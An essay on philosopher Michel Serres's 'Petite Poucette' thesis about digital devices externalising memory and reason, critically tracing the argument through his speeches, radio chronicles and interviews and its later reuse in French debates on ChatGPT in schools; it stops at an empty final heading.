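# Michel Serres in French debates on AI, cognition and education

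## What Serres argued in "Petite Poucette", and the Saint Denis image

Michel Serres (1930–2019) was a French philosopher and historian of science, a member of the Académie française and, later in life, a well-known public intellectual. In a 2011 speech and a short 2012 book, both titled *Petite Poucette* ("Little Thumbelina"), he argued that digital devices had moved part of human thought outside the head, much as writing and printing had done, and that schools had to change as a result. Some French writers on ChatGPT and schools still cite the book, especially its comparison of a person holding a computer to Saint Denis, the beheaded bishop of Paris who picked up his head and carried it.

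Serres came from Agen, in south-western France, and first studied mathematics at the naval college. Reading the philosopher and mystic Simone Weil turned him towards philosophy (Times Higher Education, *Michel Serres, 1930-2019*, 2019). He went on to the École normale supérieure, spent two years as an officer at sea, wrote a doctorate on Leibniz, taught alongside Michel Foucault and took a chair in the history of science at the Sorbonne (Entitled Opinions, *Philosopher Michel Serres*, 2008). He also taught at Stanford for nearly thirty years (Stanford News, *Renowned French philosopher, Stanford professor Michel Serres dies at 88*, 2019). When the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist asked him how he came to write *Petite Poucette*, Serres called his background on these questions "both theoretical and practical" (Obrist, *Michel Serres*). He had been publishing on communication since the 1960s, in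 a series of books named after the god Hermes, and had spent decades teaching in Silicon Valley.

### The speech of 1 March 2011

Serres first presented the argument on 1 March 2011 at the Institut de France, which groups the Académie française with four other academies. He spoke for the Académie française at the academies' joint session on "the new challenges of education". Canal Académie's *Lettre d'information Été 2019 n°2* (2019) lists the other speakers as the Institut's chancellor Gabriel de Broglie, the former education minister Xavier Darcos, and Pierre Léna of the Académie des sciences.

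In *Petite Poucette*, Serres (2011) discussed pupils before machines. He told the audience that before teaching anyone anything, one should at least know who they are. He then listed many contrasts between pupils' lives and those of earlier generations. In 1900 most people on earth worked the land, but by 2010 only about one per cent of the French did. The pupil of today expects to live past eighty, has never known a war at home, and sits in class beside children of several religions and languages. She reaches people by mobile phone, places by GPS and "all knowledge" by the web. Serres concluded that a new human being had appeared without anyone noticing. He had watched the young send text messages with both thumbs, faster than he could with his own stiff fingers, so he named them Petite Poucette and Petit Poucet. Petit Poucet is the French counterpart of Tom Thumb.

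The items on this list vary greatly in quality. The decline of farming is well documented. But Serres also told the academicians that the media had cut the length of images to seven seconds and the time allowed for an answer to fifteen, and he called these "official figures" without naming a source. His best figure came from his own institution, the Académie. He reported that successive editions of its dictionary used to differ by four or five thousand words, and that the next would differ by about thirty thousand. That is evidence of fast change in vocabulary, and perhaps in trades, since Serres attributed part of the increase to new kinds of work, but it is weak evidence about how children think. The birth date he gave for the new human also varies. The speech puts it after the Second World War, while the same sentence in the book, as reprinted in Compagnie Jean Balcon's *I Love Michel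 Serres* (2020), gives the 1970s.

Serres cautioned that new technologies were only one of the ten or twenty variables he had listed or could list, which also included longer lives, painless births and the move to the cities. But when he discussed teaching itself, he based his argument almost entirely on the technologies.

### From the teacher's body to the web

The central step in Serres's argument is a history of the *support* of knowledge, his term for what carries it. The support was once a living person, such as the scholar, the Greek bard or the West African griot, and the teacher's body served as a library. Knowledge then moved gradually into objects outside the body: first scrolls of vellum or parchment, then printed books from the Renaissance on, and now the web.

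Serres argued that each change in the medium for storing knowledge brought a change in teaching. When the Greeks took up writing, they invented *paideia*, their word for the education of the young. When printing spread, treatises on pedagogy multiplied. Serres told his audience that pedagogy had changed three times, but he described only these two changes and, for the third, simply asked "Aujourd'hui ?" ("Today?"). The third change is a prediction he reached by analogy. Two precedents, each given no more than a clause in the speech, don't establish a general rule. The analogy is still plausible, because in both cases a new way of storing knowledge altered what a teacher had to do in person.

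He then asked what schools should pass on, to whom, and how, and answered briefly. Schools should pass on knowledge, but it is already all over the web, *objectivé*, or made into an object that exists apart from anyone who knows it. They should pass it on to everyone, and everyone can now reach it. As for how, "Voilà, c'est fait" (it is done). Serres added that knowledge is also *distributed*. Schools, lecture halls and libraries concentrate people and books in one place, and he thought they were losing their reason to exist now that the same people and books could be reached from anywhere. He applied the point to the academicians he was addressing, asking why they had all gathered under their dome when he could have spoken to them from home.

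If this is right, handing over knowledge can no longer be the teacher's main task, but the inference treats access to knowledge as if it were transmission. A pupil with a physics encyclopedia in her pocket has not thereby learned any physics. Serres half conceded this in the speech, where he said that knowledge is always already transmitted "in a certain way". He conceded it outright a few years later in *Les mutations du cognitif*, an interview with two computer scientists, Abiteboul and Dowek (2018). He said there that everyone now had immediate access to a vast sum of information, but that information was not yet knowledge and nobody had built the bridge between the two. This is much more cautious than "c'est fait", and it implies that teachers still have much of the work that the speech had treated as done.

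### Why Serres would not call pupils deficient

Serres anticipated an obvious objection from teachers in 2011, that pupils might have access to everything but absorb nothing because they no longer had the memory or attention for it. He told his audience not to say this. Mental functions change with their support, he argued, and young people could not be faulted for lacking functions that belonged to an older support. The original wording could describe two things that happen together, but in a revised version of the speech, in *Eduquer au XXIe siècle*, Serres made the support the cause by adding that the functions change with it "et par lui" ("and through it").

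The general name for this process is *externalisation*, the transfer of a mental function such as memory to an outside support like writing, print or a computer. Serres stated the idea most clearly in the interview with Abiteboul and Dowek, where he said that writing and printing had externalised and objectified memory and that computing had taken the process further. On this account, the smartphone is a recent stage in a process several thousand years old.

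In *Petite Poucette*, Serres's favourite authority is Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist who preferred a well-made head to a well-filled one. Serres attributes this preference to the printing press. Before Gutenberg, anyone who practised history had to know Thucydides and Tacitus by heart, as did anyone who wanted to excel at oratory with Demosthenes and Quintilian. Montaigne could forget his authors because he had them on his library shelves. Serres treats this as a saving of memory, since it is easier to remember where a book stands than what is in it. He describes a second, "radical" saving with search engines, which remove the need to remember even the book's place on the shelf. The Académie de Nice's *Petite poucette de Michel Serres* (2017), a note from a regional education authority, places the passage on page 29 of the book.

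In Serres's account, the head has been relieved first of its contents and then of its catalogue, and he counts both losses as gains. The idea is attractive and has some force for rote memory, since people with books at hand have less to memorise. His use of Montaigne is weaker. In the *Essays*, the phrase "well-made head" describes the tutor a family should look for, not the pupil. Montaigne adds that he would like the tutor to have both a well-made and a well-filled head, though he values character and understanding more than learning. He does not mention printing there. The link between the well-made head and the press is Serres's own conjecture, which he presents as Montaigne's reason.

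Serres also told the academicians that the cognitive sciences show that using the web, thumbing messages or consulting Wikipedia or Facebook does not excite the same neurons or areas of the cortex as using a book, a slate or an exercise book. He named no study or researcher, and the revised text repeats the sentence without adding either. From there he went on to say that the young can handle several pieces of information at once, that they do not know or synthesise as their elders did, and finally that they "no longer have the same head". Even if the claim about neurons is correct, two activities can draw on different parts of the brain without leading the people who practise them to reason differently from each other. Serres's conclusion needs evidence about what pupils can and cannot do, and he offered none in the speech.

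### The book

Le Pommier published *Petite Poucette* in 2012 in its "Manifestes" series. The book repeats much of the speech with light changes, then turns to the classroom, which the speech had barely discussed. Until this very morning, Serres writes, a teacher delivered knowledge that already lay partly in books, speaking the written word aloud and asking for silence to do so. Now Petite Poucette chatters, because everybody already has all of that knowledge at hand on the web, on Wikipedia and on the phone. Serres says it is there "with no more errors than in the best encyclopedias", though the passage gives no source for the comparison. He says nobody needs the old loudspeakers any more and announces "the end of the era of knowledge".

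Teachers have tended to remember the loudspeaker, but Serres immediately makes an exception for the rare and original person who invents. He thinks a lecture that contains something new still deserves a silent audience. He also still saw a role for other teachers. *Serres on Education* (van der Tuin and Zuurmond, 2021) quotes lines from the English edition in which he asks teachers who are used to speaking to learn to listen. Van der Tuin and Zuurmond argue that he never gave up on the teacher, and that his teacher is a guide who helps students turn a flood of information into something they understand. They draw much of this from his earlier book *Le Tiers-Instruit* (1991), which compares learning to swimming across a river. The guide is harder to find in *Petite Poucette* itself.

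The book sold very well for a work of philosophy. According to the introduction to Serres's interview with Obrist, it had been on the French bestseller list since its release and had passed 100,000 copies, but almost nobody in the English-speaking world had heard of it. An Italian translation, *Non è mondo per vecchi* (roughly "no world for the old"), had appeared by May 2013, and an English one, *Thumbelina*, followed in 2015. Serres's radio column and many interviews brought the argument to people who never read the book.

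### The head in the hands

Serres took the story of Saint Denis from the *Golden Legend*, Jacobus de Voragine's medieval collection of saints' lives. He added it for the book, and it does not appear in the 2011 speech. Two reviews, the Italian critic Belpoliti's *1 testa mozzata e 5 stelle* (2013) and the Institute of Network Cultures' *Of Thumbs and Heads* (2014), retell the passage at some length and agree on the essentials.

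The Romans capture Denis, the first bishop of Paris, during the persecutions under the emperor Domitian and sentence him to be beheaded at the top of the hill later called Montmartre. The soldiers are too lazy to climb all the way, so they behead him halfway up. Denis gets to his feet, picks up his head and continues the climb with it in his hands. In the Institute of Network Cultures' version, the soldiers run away in horror.

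Serres says Petite Poucette is in the same position as Saint Denis. When she opens her computer, her head is in front of her, or in her hands, or these days in her pocket. Belpoliti lists what Serres puts into this "box": a memory far more powerful than ours, an imagination stocked with millions of images, and a reason that solves problem after problem. The image moves all three faculties from the skull to a place outside the body, though readers often take it to be about memory alone. It differs in this from the history of supports, from the bard to the web, which is about where people keep knowledge.

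Serres argues that intuition remains on Petite Poucette's shoulders, "renewed and living" in the Institute of Network Cultures' translation. Learning has moved into the computer and left her "the incandescent joy of invention", in the words of the English edition that van der Tuin and Zuurmond quote. He then asks, in a joke that is also his thesis, whether we are condemned to become intelligent. People who can no longer stand out by remembering things can do so only by having new ideas.

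A beheading is an odd image for good news, but Serres reads it as a miracle in which Denis walks on uphill and his executioners lose their nerve. It is a memorable picture of externalisation, which must be part of the reason it has lasted. But the legend is not evidence that invention stays behind when memory and reason leave, or that a person can invent much with little in memory to work on. Serres assumed the first, and most of his critics begin with the second.

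Serres based his idea of a school for such heads on a department store. Aristide Boucicaut founded Le Bon Marché in Paris, and Émile Zola modelled the shopkeeper Octave Mouret on him in the novel *Au Bonheur des Dames*. Mouret, on a whim, turns the orderly layout of his shop into a labyrinth, so that customers looking for one thing stumble on another, and sales soar. Serres wanted universities to do the same, so that disciplines that never meet would run into each other. Order is practical, he writes in a passage that van der Tuin and Zuurmond reproduce, but it can imprison, and invention needs some looseness. The reviewer for the Institute of Network Cultures accepted the point about chance discovery but disliked the model, asking whether anyone wanted universities to become even more like shopping malls.

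Serres had in mind the tools of about 2010: search engines, Wikipedia, Facebook, GPS and text messages. He was thinking of a student who looks something up while the professor is still talking, or, as he told Obrist, of a patient who reads about her symptoms on Wikipedia before she sees the doctor. These services find, store and carry what other people have written, but none of them would write the student's essay for her. By 2018 he had gone a little further, telling Abiteboul and Dowek that some programs already solve problems that are beyond us, and that reasoning was therefore changing along with memory. He was less sure about imagination, and asked whether, with so many images within reach on the network, we are losing the ability to form our own or finding another relation to them.

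## How radio, interviews and lectures spread the argument

Serres had been making parts of this argument in public for about fifteen years before the book appeared. In October 1997 he gave the opening lecture at a congress of Quebec's cégeps, the colleges between secondary school and university. In the printed version, Serres (1998) presented his subject as one of coding and storage, told the audience that he might well be mistaken, and asked for their criticism. Le Monde's *Lo virtual es la misma carne del hombre* (2001), a Spanish version of a June 2001 interview in the Paris daily, opens by comparing the new technologies with writing and printing. When the interviewer raised the complaint that the internet was cutting people off from reality, Serres answered with the example of Madame Bovary, who was bored in Normandy and conducted most of her love life in her imagination, which implies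 that the virtual is much older than the computer.

### Sunday evenings with Michel Polacco

Radio gave Serres a much larger audience. Michel Polacco, who ran the public news station France Info, invited him to discuss a theme from the news each week on a programme they called *Le sens de l'info* ("The meaning of the news"). Watkin (2019), in *Michel Serres book project update*, dates the first broadcast to 5 September 2004 and the last to 14 July 2018, and repeats an estimate of up to four million listeners a week. That estimate is best read as a peak, since franceinfo (2018) put the entire station's daily audience at 4.5 million. But even a tenth of four million would exceed the French sales of *Petite Poucette*, which Watkin puts at just over 300,000.

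The programme went out on Sunday evenings, at least in its early years, and the printed volumes took their title from the slot. France Info and Le Pommier jointly published the first conversations in the 299-page *Petites chroniques du dimanche soir* (Serres and Polacco, 2006), and the series ran to at least six volumes. Each conversation was short. One on Wikipedia, from the second volume (2007), fills three printed pages, or roughly six minutes of speech. It also served as the preface to Paumier and Devouard's *Wikipédia*, a handbook for users of the encyclopedia. In the conversation, Serres praises Florence Devouard as the volunteer who runs Wikipedia.

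Polacco begins by asking whether an online encyclopedia written by its own readers can have any standing with a member of the Académie française. Serres says he is an enthusiast, first of all because Wikipedia is free. If you have bread and I buy it for two euros, he explains, you end up with the euros and I end up with the bread. He calls this a zero-sum game and the principle of economics. But if you teach me a theorem, I gain it and you still have it. Schools, he says, pass on this "productive imbalance".

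Serres's economics is shaky, because when a hungry person buys bread, both sides come away with something they wanted more, so the sale is not zero-sum. His point about the theorem is sounder, since a theorem is what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. In his example, someone who knows the theorem has to teach it and someone else has to learn it, so in 2007 Serres was still describing the school as the place where knowledge multiplies. By the 2011 speech he was telling the academicians that the web had already transmitted it. The example reappears in Compagnie Jean Balcon's *C'était mieux avant* (2020), the script of a public reading in Toulouse, where the bread costs one euro and the gift is a Verlaine sonnet or Pythagoras's theorem, which one person again teaches to another.

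Polacco objects that nobody has validated Wikipedia's content, so it could be anything. Serres replies that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has 2.93 errors per article and Wikipedia 3.86, a difference he calls practically nil. He names no source, but the figures match a comparison of 42 science entries that *Nature* published in December 2005. Wikipedia's figure is about a third higher than Britannica's, which is far from nil, and science entries are a poor guide to the rest of an encyclopedia. Serres later repeated the conclusion in *Petite Poucette* but left out the figures, so its readers could not use them to check his claim, as listeners could in 2007.

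He follows the statistics with a story. An American reader wanted to check a chapter of Serres's book *Rameaux*, which has the young Saint Paul studying in Jerusalem under Gamaliel. At half past ten in the morning, the reader found a claim on Wikipedia that Paul had spent his youth selling vanilla ice cream in New Jersey. By noon, anonymous volunteers had restored Gamaliel. The story works well on radio and shows how quickly Wikipedia's editors can remove a prank, but it is less reassuring about ordinary mistakes. The ice cream claim was obviously false, and the reader had Serres's book to compare it with, whereas a plausible wrong date might stay up for years.

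Serres asks whom he should trust if not experts, but adds that they are only human and that traditional libraries contain as many blunders as Wikipedia. He is delighted by a community that checks itself and could defy all authority. When Polacco raises the risk of manipulation, Serres answers that honesty has won out over suspicion, and wonders whether we should sometimes be suspicious of suspicion itself.

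In the exchange that bears most directly on *Petite Poucette*, Polacco imagines people one day carrying Wikipedia inside their heads and asks whether this would amount to absolute knowledge. Serres says absolute knowledge does not exist because knowledge changes too fast. Professors of the hard sciences, he says, now teach only a small part of what they learned as students. When Polacco asks again, imagining a little chip in his own brain or Serres's, Serres distinguishes *savoir* from *connaissance*, which he explains as acquisition and understanding. English usually translates both words as "knowledge". Serres says the gap between them is so wide that the room for progress is infinite.

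Four years before his 2011 speech, Serres distinguished acquiring knowledge from understanding it. If a chip completed the acquisition, the person would still have to understand what they had acquired. This is a better answer to the worry that access is not learning than anything in the 2011 speech, where he did not use the distinction. But he gave it only one sentence before returning to the subject of free things and recommending open-source software.

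### Lectures on what people lose and gain

In lectures Serres had an hour instead of six minutes, and he used it to talk about history. In *Exo-Darwinisme Numérique* (2007), the technology consultant Olivier Ezratty summarised a lecture that Serres gave in 2005 at the École Polytechnique, the engineering school near Paris. According to Ezratty, Serres used the term "exo-darwinism" for externalisation on the scale of human evolution, in which each transfer raises humans to a higher intellectual level. In this account, once our ancestors walked upright, they could grasp things with their hands instead of mostly with their mouths, which left the mouth free for speech. Much later, with printing, people lost a large part of their memory but became better at integrating what they knew, and the computer has amplified both effects.

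The scheme turns the Saint Denis image into a general rule that every loss makes a gain possible. It also treats two different processes as one. Walking upright changed bodies through natural selection over millions of years, without anyone choosing it, whereas printing changed habits within a few generations, and a child today could still be taught to memorise as the ancients did. Freeing the hands led to speech, but search engines won't necessarily lead to a comparable gain.

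Ezratty liked the lecture and recommended it warmly, but he objected that Serres did not mention the people each new technology leaves behind. Some have no access to the tools, and others use them so heavily that they regress. For the second group, Ezratty cited the paediatrics researcher Frederick Zimmerman, whose work linked heavy viewing of poor-quality television before the age of five to attention problems, aggression and poor sleep. Those findings concern young children watching television, so they are weak evidence about students using Wikipedia. Still, the objection identifies a weakness in Serres's history, which describes how "man" gains on average, because an average can rise while many pupils do worse.

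In December 2007 Serres gave the best-known of these lectures, "Les nouvelles technologies : révolution culturelle et cognitive", in Lille, at the fortieth anniversary of Inria, the French national research institute for computer science. Ledru (2008), in *Retour sur le forum des 40 ans de l'INRIA*, written for a free-software site, reported that Serres had won over the audience and had used past revolutions to explain why the new technologies were radically changing society. Another plenary speaker, the computer scientist Di Cosmo (2007), asked whether the fashionable "web 2.0" deserved to be called a revolution, given that the technologies behind it were not as new as people imagined. The two positions are compatible, since an old technique can have new effects once everybody has it.

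More than ten years later, the computer scientists Abiteboul and Dowek still referred their readers to the lecture, which they called "lumineuse".

Some of what Serres said on these occasions spread without any argument. In January 2013 he opened a joint programme of several Paris higher education institutions with a story about the French word for computer, *ordinateur*. In the 1950s, he said, scientists at a table in the canteen of the École normale supérieure were trying to translate "computer". They could not use *compteur*, because it already meant a gas or electricity meter. The only literary student at the table, a specialist in medieval Latin, asked what the machine did and recognised the *Deus ordinator* of twelfth-century theology, the God who puts things in order. Serres's moral was that invention comes from mixing disciplines. In *Pourquoi dit-on « ordinateur » ?*, Rondeau turned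 the story into a worksheet for people learning French.

Serres admitted that he had not been at the table, and the usual account is different. Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin at the Sorbonne, proposed the word in a letter to IBM France in April 1955, where he remarked that a standard dictionary already listed it as an adjective for God. The word's religious meaning is therefore genuine, but the canteen story is doubtful. Serres's stories about Montaigne's bookshelves or a reader in America also often make a sound point, though he may have embellished the details in retelling them.

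### Two late interviews

*Pantopie* (2014), a book of interviews with Martin Legros and Sven Ortoli of *Philosophie Magazine*, covers Serres's whole career. He coined the title from the Greek for "all places", and the subtitle is *de Hermès à Petite Poucette*. Readers who knew Petite Poucette as a girl with a phone could now see her as the latest in a long line of characters. Watkin explains that Serres preferred to think with such characters rather than with abstract concepts because he thought a concrete character could bring together a whole world. Hermes, the messenger god, is the main figure in the early books. In *La Légende des anges* (1993), a crowd of messenger angels replaces him. With Petite Poucette, anyone who has a mobile phone can take on the role.

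In *Pantopie*, Serres recalls suggesting to the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, decades earlier, that communication would soon overtake production, and being called a fascist for it. This makes the enthusiasm for technology in his 2012 book look much less sudden. He was early and broadly right, but his forecast was about the economy and society, and its accuracy is no reason to trust him on how phones affect pupils' reasoning.

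In *Pantopie*, Serres recalls a priest with whom he translated Greek plays in the holidays asking what he would study in his last year of school. Serres said philosophy, but the priest told him to take mathematics instead, because he was good at arts. When Serres protested that he knew nothing about mathematics, the priest replied, "So much the better!", and Serres did as he was told. Watkin finds these childhood stories a little too neat, with every detail pointing towards the later philosophy, and this one does illustrate Serres's belief in crossing between disciplines almost too well. It also shows an adult using his authority to send a boy towards something he would not have looked up for himself, and *Petite Poucette* leaves little room for teachers who do that.

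Serres complains in the same book that he never became famous for a single idea, as Derrida did for deconstruction. "I have no logo," he says, and he thinks a philosophy does not spread without one. But *Petite Poucette* had been out for two years by then, and its girl with the thumbs was serving fairly well as his logo.

A year later, in *Le Gaucher boiteux* (2015), he asked what thinking is if not, at the very least, receiving, emitting, storing and processing information. Watkin quotes the line to explain the idea of a figure, but it also matters for the argument about cognition because a computer performs all four operations. If they are the minimum of thought, whatever stays on Petite Poucette's shoulders has to be something beyond them.

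Abiteboul and Dowek interviewed Serres near the end of his life. They published the interview on *Binaire*, a computing blog hosted by *Le Monde*, and again in the June 2018 bulletin of the Société informatique de France, the French learned society for computing. In it, Serres sees changes in memory, imagination and reasoning, and concludes that "our whole cognitive organisation" is being transformed. His only evidence for the change in reasoning is that software solves problems we cannot, which does not show that the people who use it reason differently.

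Serres returns to the distinction from the Wikipedia chronicle, now as one between information and knowledge, and gives it more weight. He calls knowledge the next challenge for computing, though one might have expected him to give that task to teachers. He then applies the distinction to politicians. Laurent Fabius, the former prime minister, had invited him to an evening on law, much of it devoted to the environment, and Serres found jurists, philosophers and sociologists there but no scientists. When he told Fabius that they were going to decide on things they didn't understand, Fabius replied that they had information. Serres answered, "You have information, but you don't have knowledge!"

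Serres had also become less optimistic. On the radio in 2007 he had said that honesty prevailed over suspicion, but by 2018 he thought the main danger of social networks was *bobards*, or tall stories, along with rumour and hatred. He did not claim to know whether they had decided Donald Trump's election, but he said that those who inherited the Enlightenment's faith in progress had perhaps trusted it too much, and that universal access to information had drawbacks. He also expected computing to destroy far more jobs than it created, and thought the greatest philosopher of the century would be whoever imagined a society of leisure.

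This version of the argument barely mentions schools. Education comes up once, in a list of things that unemployment affects, and universities come up only because Paris was building one campus for the humanities and another, many kilometres away, for the sciences. Petite Poucette appears only in the interviewers' introduction and their suggestions for further reading. A reader who knew Serres only from this interview would take him for a theorist of computing and society, and would not learn that he had once told teachers their pupils already had all the knowledge at hand.

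### The notices of June 2019

Serres died on 1 June 2019, aged 88. Short notices of his death described him by his titles and professions. SBS French's *Le journal de la semaine en France*, a weekly bulletin for French speakers in Australia, called him a "French philosopher, theorist and writer". Stanford's news service called him a "renowned French philosopher" and Stanford professor. In France, Atlantico's *Le philosophe Michel Serres est décédé* (2019) called him a philosopher in the headline and an "academician, writer and historian of science" below it. He had become a historian of science partly against his will. Watkin recounts that the philosophers at the Sorbonne would not accept him. In the dedication of his book *Rome*, Serres thanked the historians who took him in after a "pressure group" had expelled him from philosophy, his "former paradise".

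## Who cites Serres on AI and schools, and what for

Serres died three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was left to others to connect *Petite Poucette* with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). An education authority used the book to introduce ChatGPT to teachers in early 2023, and an essayist who runs AI workshops drew on it twice in the summer of 2025. The documented cases are too few and scattered to show how widely French educators rely on Serres, but they do show which parts of his argument people use and which they leave out.

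### A sheet for teachers in Clermont-Ferrand

The earliest is *ChatGPT et les IA génératives*, a February 2023 advice sheet for teachers from the Académie de Clermont-Ferrand, a regional branch of the education ministry. Its subtitle begins "Faire avec", which can mean both working with something and putting up with it. One heading reads "Petite Poucette et 175 milliards de paramètres". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and OpenAI published the 175 billion figure in 2020 for GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind the first ChatGPT.

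The authority recalls that in 2012 Serres raised the question of teaching in the age of the internet and social networks, and then quotes him: "Le seul acte intellectuel authentique, c'est l'invention" (the only authentic intellectual act is invention). It cites the book but gives no page. The sentence is not in the 2011 speech, so if the attribution is right, Serres added it when he expanded the speech. It would fit there, since in the book the rare lecturer who invents still gets a silent audience, but it is a much stronger claim. Taken literally, it means that a pupil who works through the proof of Pythagoras's theorem and understands it has done nothing authentically intellectual, because somebody else found the proof first. On the radio in 2007, Serres had used one person teaching another a theorem as his example of what schools do well.

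The authority wants teachers to learn the basic concepts of AI and to take a position on copyright, sustainability and the hidden human labour behind these systems. It suggests that pupils use a chatbot to practise a foreign language or rehearse an interview, compare its answers with other sources, look for bias, and analyse its imitation of an author's style. Teachers can use it to draft exercises, multiple-choice questions, emails and comments on pupils. The authority also asks them to reconsider how they assess pupils, and to find out what pupils already do with AI before deciding where the digital divide lies.

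A teacher could cross out Serres's name and the line about invention and still have the same list, so the sheet uses him more as decoration than as argument. The quotation is also hard to reconcile with part of the list. The writing help the authority suggests includes proposing ideas and building a plan. If invention is the only act that counts, those are the last tasks a pupil should hand to a machine, and correcting spelling is among the first.

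The authority does say that these applications "ne raisonnent pas" (do not reason) and only assist intellectual work, which would leave the inventing to the pupil. This was a more modest view of machines than that of Serres, whose Saint Denis passage had already placed reason in the computer. The claim that the applications do not reason also fit the ChatGPT of early 2023 much better than later models.

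### One sentence, from the web to AI

Benoît Labourdette's *Education in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on Serres more heavily. Labourdette published the essay on his own website on 23 June 2025, writing as an educator for other educators. He recounts in *The Entangled Person* that he led an AI oversight committee for a year at the Forum des images, a Paris film centre, and ran workshops on creating with AI at the Centre Pompidou and elsewhere. In the summer of 2023 he offered conversations with ChatGPT to people with addictions and to children in care.

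The essay reuses a sentence from 2011 in which Serres warned his audience against calling pupils deficient: "Ne dites surtout pas que l'élève manque des fonctions cognitives". He meant the functions needed to assimilate knowledge "ainsi distribué" (distributed in this way). That phrase refers to his description of the web, so he was talking about knowledge that other people had already produced and that pupils could now reach from anywhere.

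But earlier in the same speech, he had come close to saying what he told teachers not to say. He accused the adults who run the media of having "méticuleusement détruit" (meticulously destroyed) young people's faculty of attention. Attention is surely a cognitive function, and he described it as destroyed rather than transformed. On a charitable reading, he blamed television for the damage and expected the web to train other capacities, but he never said so.

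The passage changed slightly between the speech and the book. In the speech, Serres said "Cette tête a muté" (this head has mutated) straight after mentioning Montaigne, so it was unclear whether he meant Montaigne's head or the pupil's. In the book, as Labourdette later quoted it in English, the head "has just mutated once again", so there are two mutations and the second is happening now. Labourdette's quotation in June includes the words "and through it", which are not in the speech, so he was almost certainly working from the book.

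Labourdette introduces the sentence with a remark about young people constantly on their phones, then says that Serres's intuition "takes on a new dimension today with artificial intelligence". In his account, writing and printing transformed memory, and AI "provokes an even more radical mutation". He concludes that educators and children no longer live in the same cognitive world, and that the educator's job is to connect the two cultures. He calls the change an "anthropological fact", neither good nor bad in itself.

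The essay uses Serres's sentence for a different purpose, without the description of the web that gave "thus distributed" its meaning. The phrase does not fit a chatbot's answer very well, because a paragraph that ChatGPT composes for a pupil was usually not anywhere on the web before the pupil asked for it. Serres was discussing how pupils take in knowledge, whereas Labourdette's learners can also "generate complex texts, create images or analyze data" with the machine's help. A teacher who receives an essay written by ChatGPT will rarely complain that the pupil lacks the functions to assimilate knowledge. The usual complaint is that the pupil did not use them, which Serres's sentence does not address. Pupils could already copy from Wikipedia in 2011, but a teacher could then find the original.

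Labourdette offers no more evidence for the new mutation than Serres did for the old one. He writes that the neurosciences show how the brain "adapts and reconfigures itself" around new cognitive tools, but names no study. He adds a programme in which teachers would move from transmitting knowledge to accompanying pupils, who need to learn how to question and check what they read. Pupils would also ask who controls the AI systems they use, where the companies host them and what biases they carry. He emphasises "psychosocial skills" such as empathy and cooperation, and mentions the Ministry of Justice's work on these skills with people who have had little chance to acquire them.

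This call to change teaching is the most useful part of the essay, and most of it doesn't depend on Serres. Pupils would have good reason to ask who controls a chatbot even if their minds worked exactly like their grandparents'.

Labourdette's other main authority, the philosopher Jacques Rancière, is harder to combine with Serres. Rancière's *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987) is about Joseph Jacotot, who in 1818 taught French to Dutch-speaking students without knowing their language. Labourdette concludes from it that learning need not come from a master who explains, and adds that if machines can supply explanations instantly, the teacher is free to accompany pupils instead. But Rancière objected to explanation itself, which he thought taught students that they could not understand without a master. A machine that explains everything on request would do what he objected to. Jacotot's students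 had a bilingual edition of a novel, and they learned by comparing the two texts and repeating the French until they knew it. Much of that work was memorising, which Serres was glad to see people freed from.

### The same passage in defence of TikTok

Seven weeks later, in *Petite Poucette 2.0*, Labourdette (2025) used the sentence again, this time about social networks. He argues that people who say endless scrolling destroys attention are repeating "word for word" what the powerful said against the printing press in the fifteenth century, when their real fear was losing control of information. He quotes none of these fifteenth-century critics. In his view, today's equivalents are established journalists, teachers and experts who want to discredit anyone who speaks without their approval.

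Labourdette uses Serres to argue that people once worried print would ruin memory, but their minds adapted and will adapt again. This precedent gives some reason for patience with a new medium, but it cannot settle whether a particular worry is justified, and someone could use it against any criticism of any technology. It also helps Labourdette answer critics by pointing to their motives. A teacher who says that her pupils cannot concentrate may well be protecting her authority, but she may also be right.

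Serres is an odd choice to support this defence. He thought seven-second images had destroyed young people's attention, so he might not have welcomed a service built on short videos. By 2018 he considered tall stories, rumour and hatred the main danger of social networks, whereas Labourdette calls the relaxing of some moderation on X and Facebook "excellent news for democracy". Labourdette has better support from Serres when he praises TikTok's algorithm for showing people things they were not looking for. Serres admired something similar in the department store with the labyrinthine layout, although Labourdette does not mention it. The shopkeeper's aim was to sell more, and a platform funded by advertising has a similar reason to keep people browsing.

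Labourdette also quotes Serres as writing of Petite Poucette, "Her head is available for invention." He gives no page, and the line does not appear in the long extract from the book that he prints just below, though it resembles the end of the Saint Denis passage. Both he and the Clermont-Ferrand authority quote Serres on invention, but neither tells the story of the saint or uses Serres to warn that pupils might lose the ability to think. The beheading could illustrate that warning, but a writer would have to present it as an execution, whereas Serres presents it as a miracle.

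### The warning comes from Plato

The idea of externalisation is not unique to Serres, and people can apply it to AI by citing another authority. In his slides *L'École et l'éducation face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Philippe Meirieu, an education scholar at the University of Lyon 2, calls generative AI a possible new stage in the externalisation of memory, after writing, the book, the library, audiovisual media and the internet. His list is nearly the same as the history of supports in Serres's 2011 speech, but he turns to Plato's *Phaedrus* to ask whether this externalisation is a good thing.

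In that dialogue, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and knowledge. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memory. They will hear about many things without a teacher to instruct them, and will seem knowledgeable without being so. The texts that quote Serres lack this warning, which also addresses the gap between access and learning that he passed over too quickly in 2011.

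Meirieu's slides also include a quoted passage that extends the old argument. According to the passage, schools were designed for a time when knowledge was scarce and the teacher was the most cultivated person in the room, but tomorrow pupils will have "dans leurs poches des professeurs personnels" (personal teachers in their pockets), full-time and for every subject. This is a much bigger claim than the one in the extract from *Petite Poucette* that Labourdette reprints, where the girl's pocket holds small volumes of knowledge, tucked under her handkerchief. A pupil with a library in her pocket might still need someone to help her understand it, which was the role Serres's defenders found for the teacher.

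Meirieu writes warily that a robot that adapts to each pupil "seems" to solve all the school's problems by finally separating instruction from socialisation. That separation would be a loss to anyone who thinks children go to school partly to learn with and from other children. Serres had been less worried about giving up the shared classroom.

### The ministry's rules

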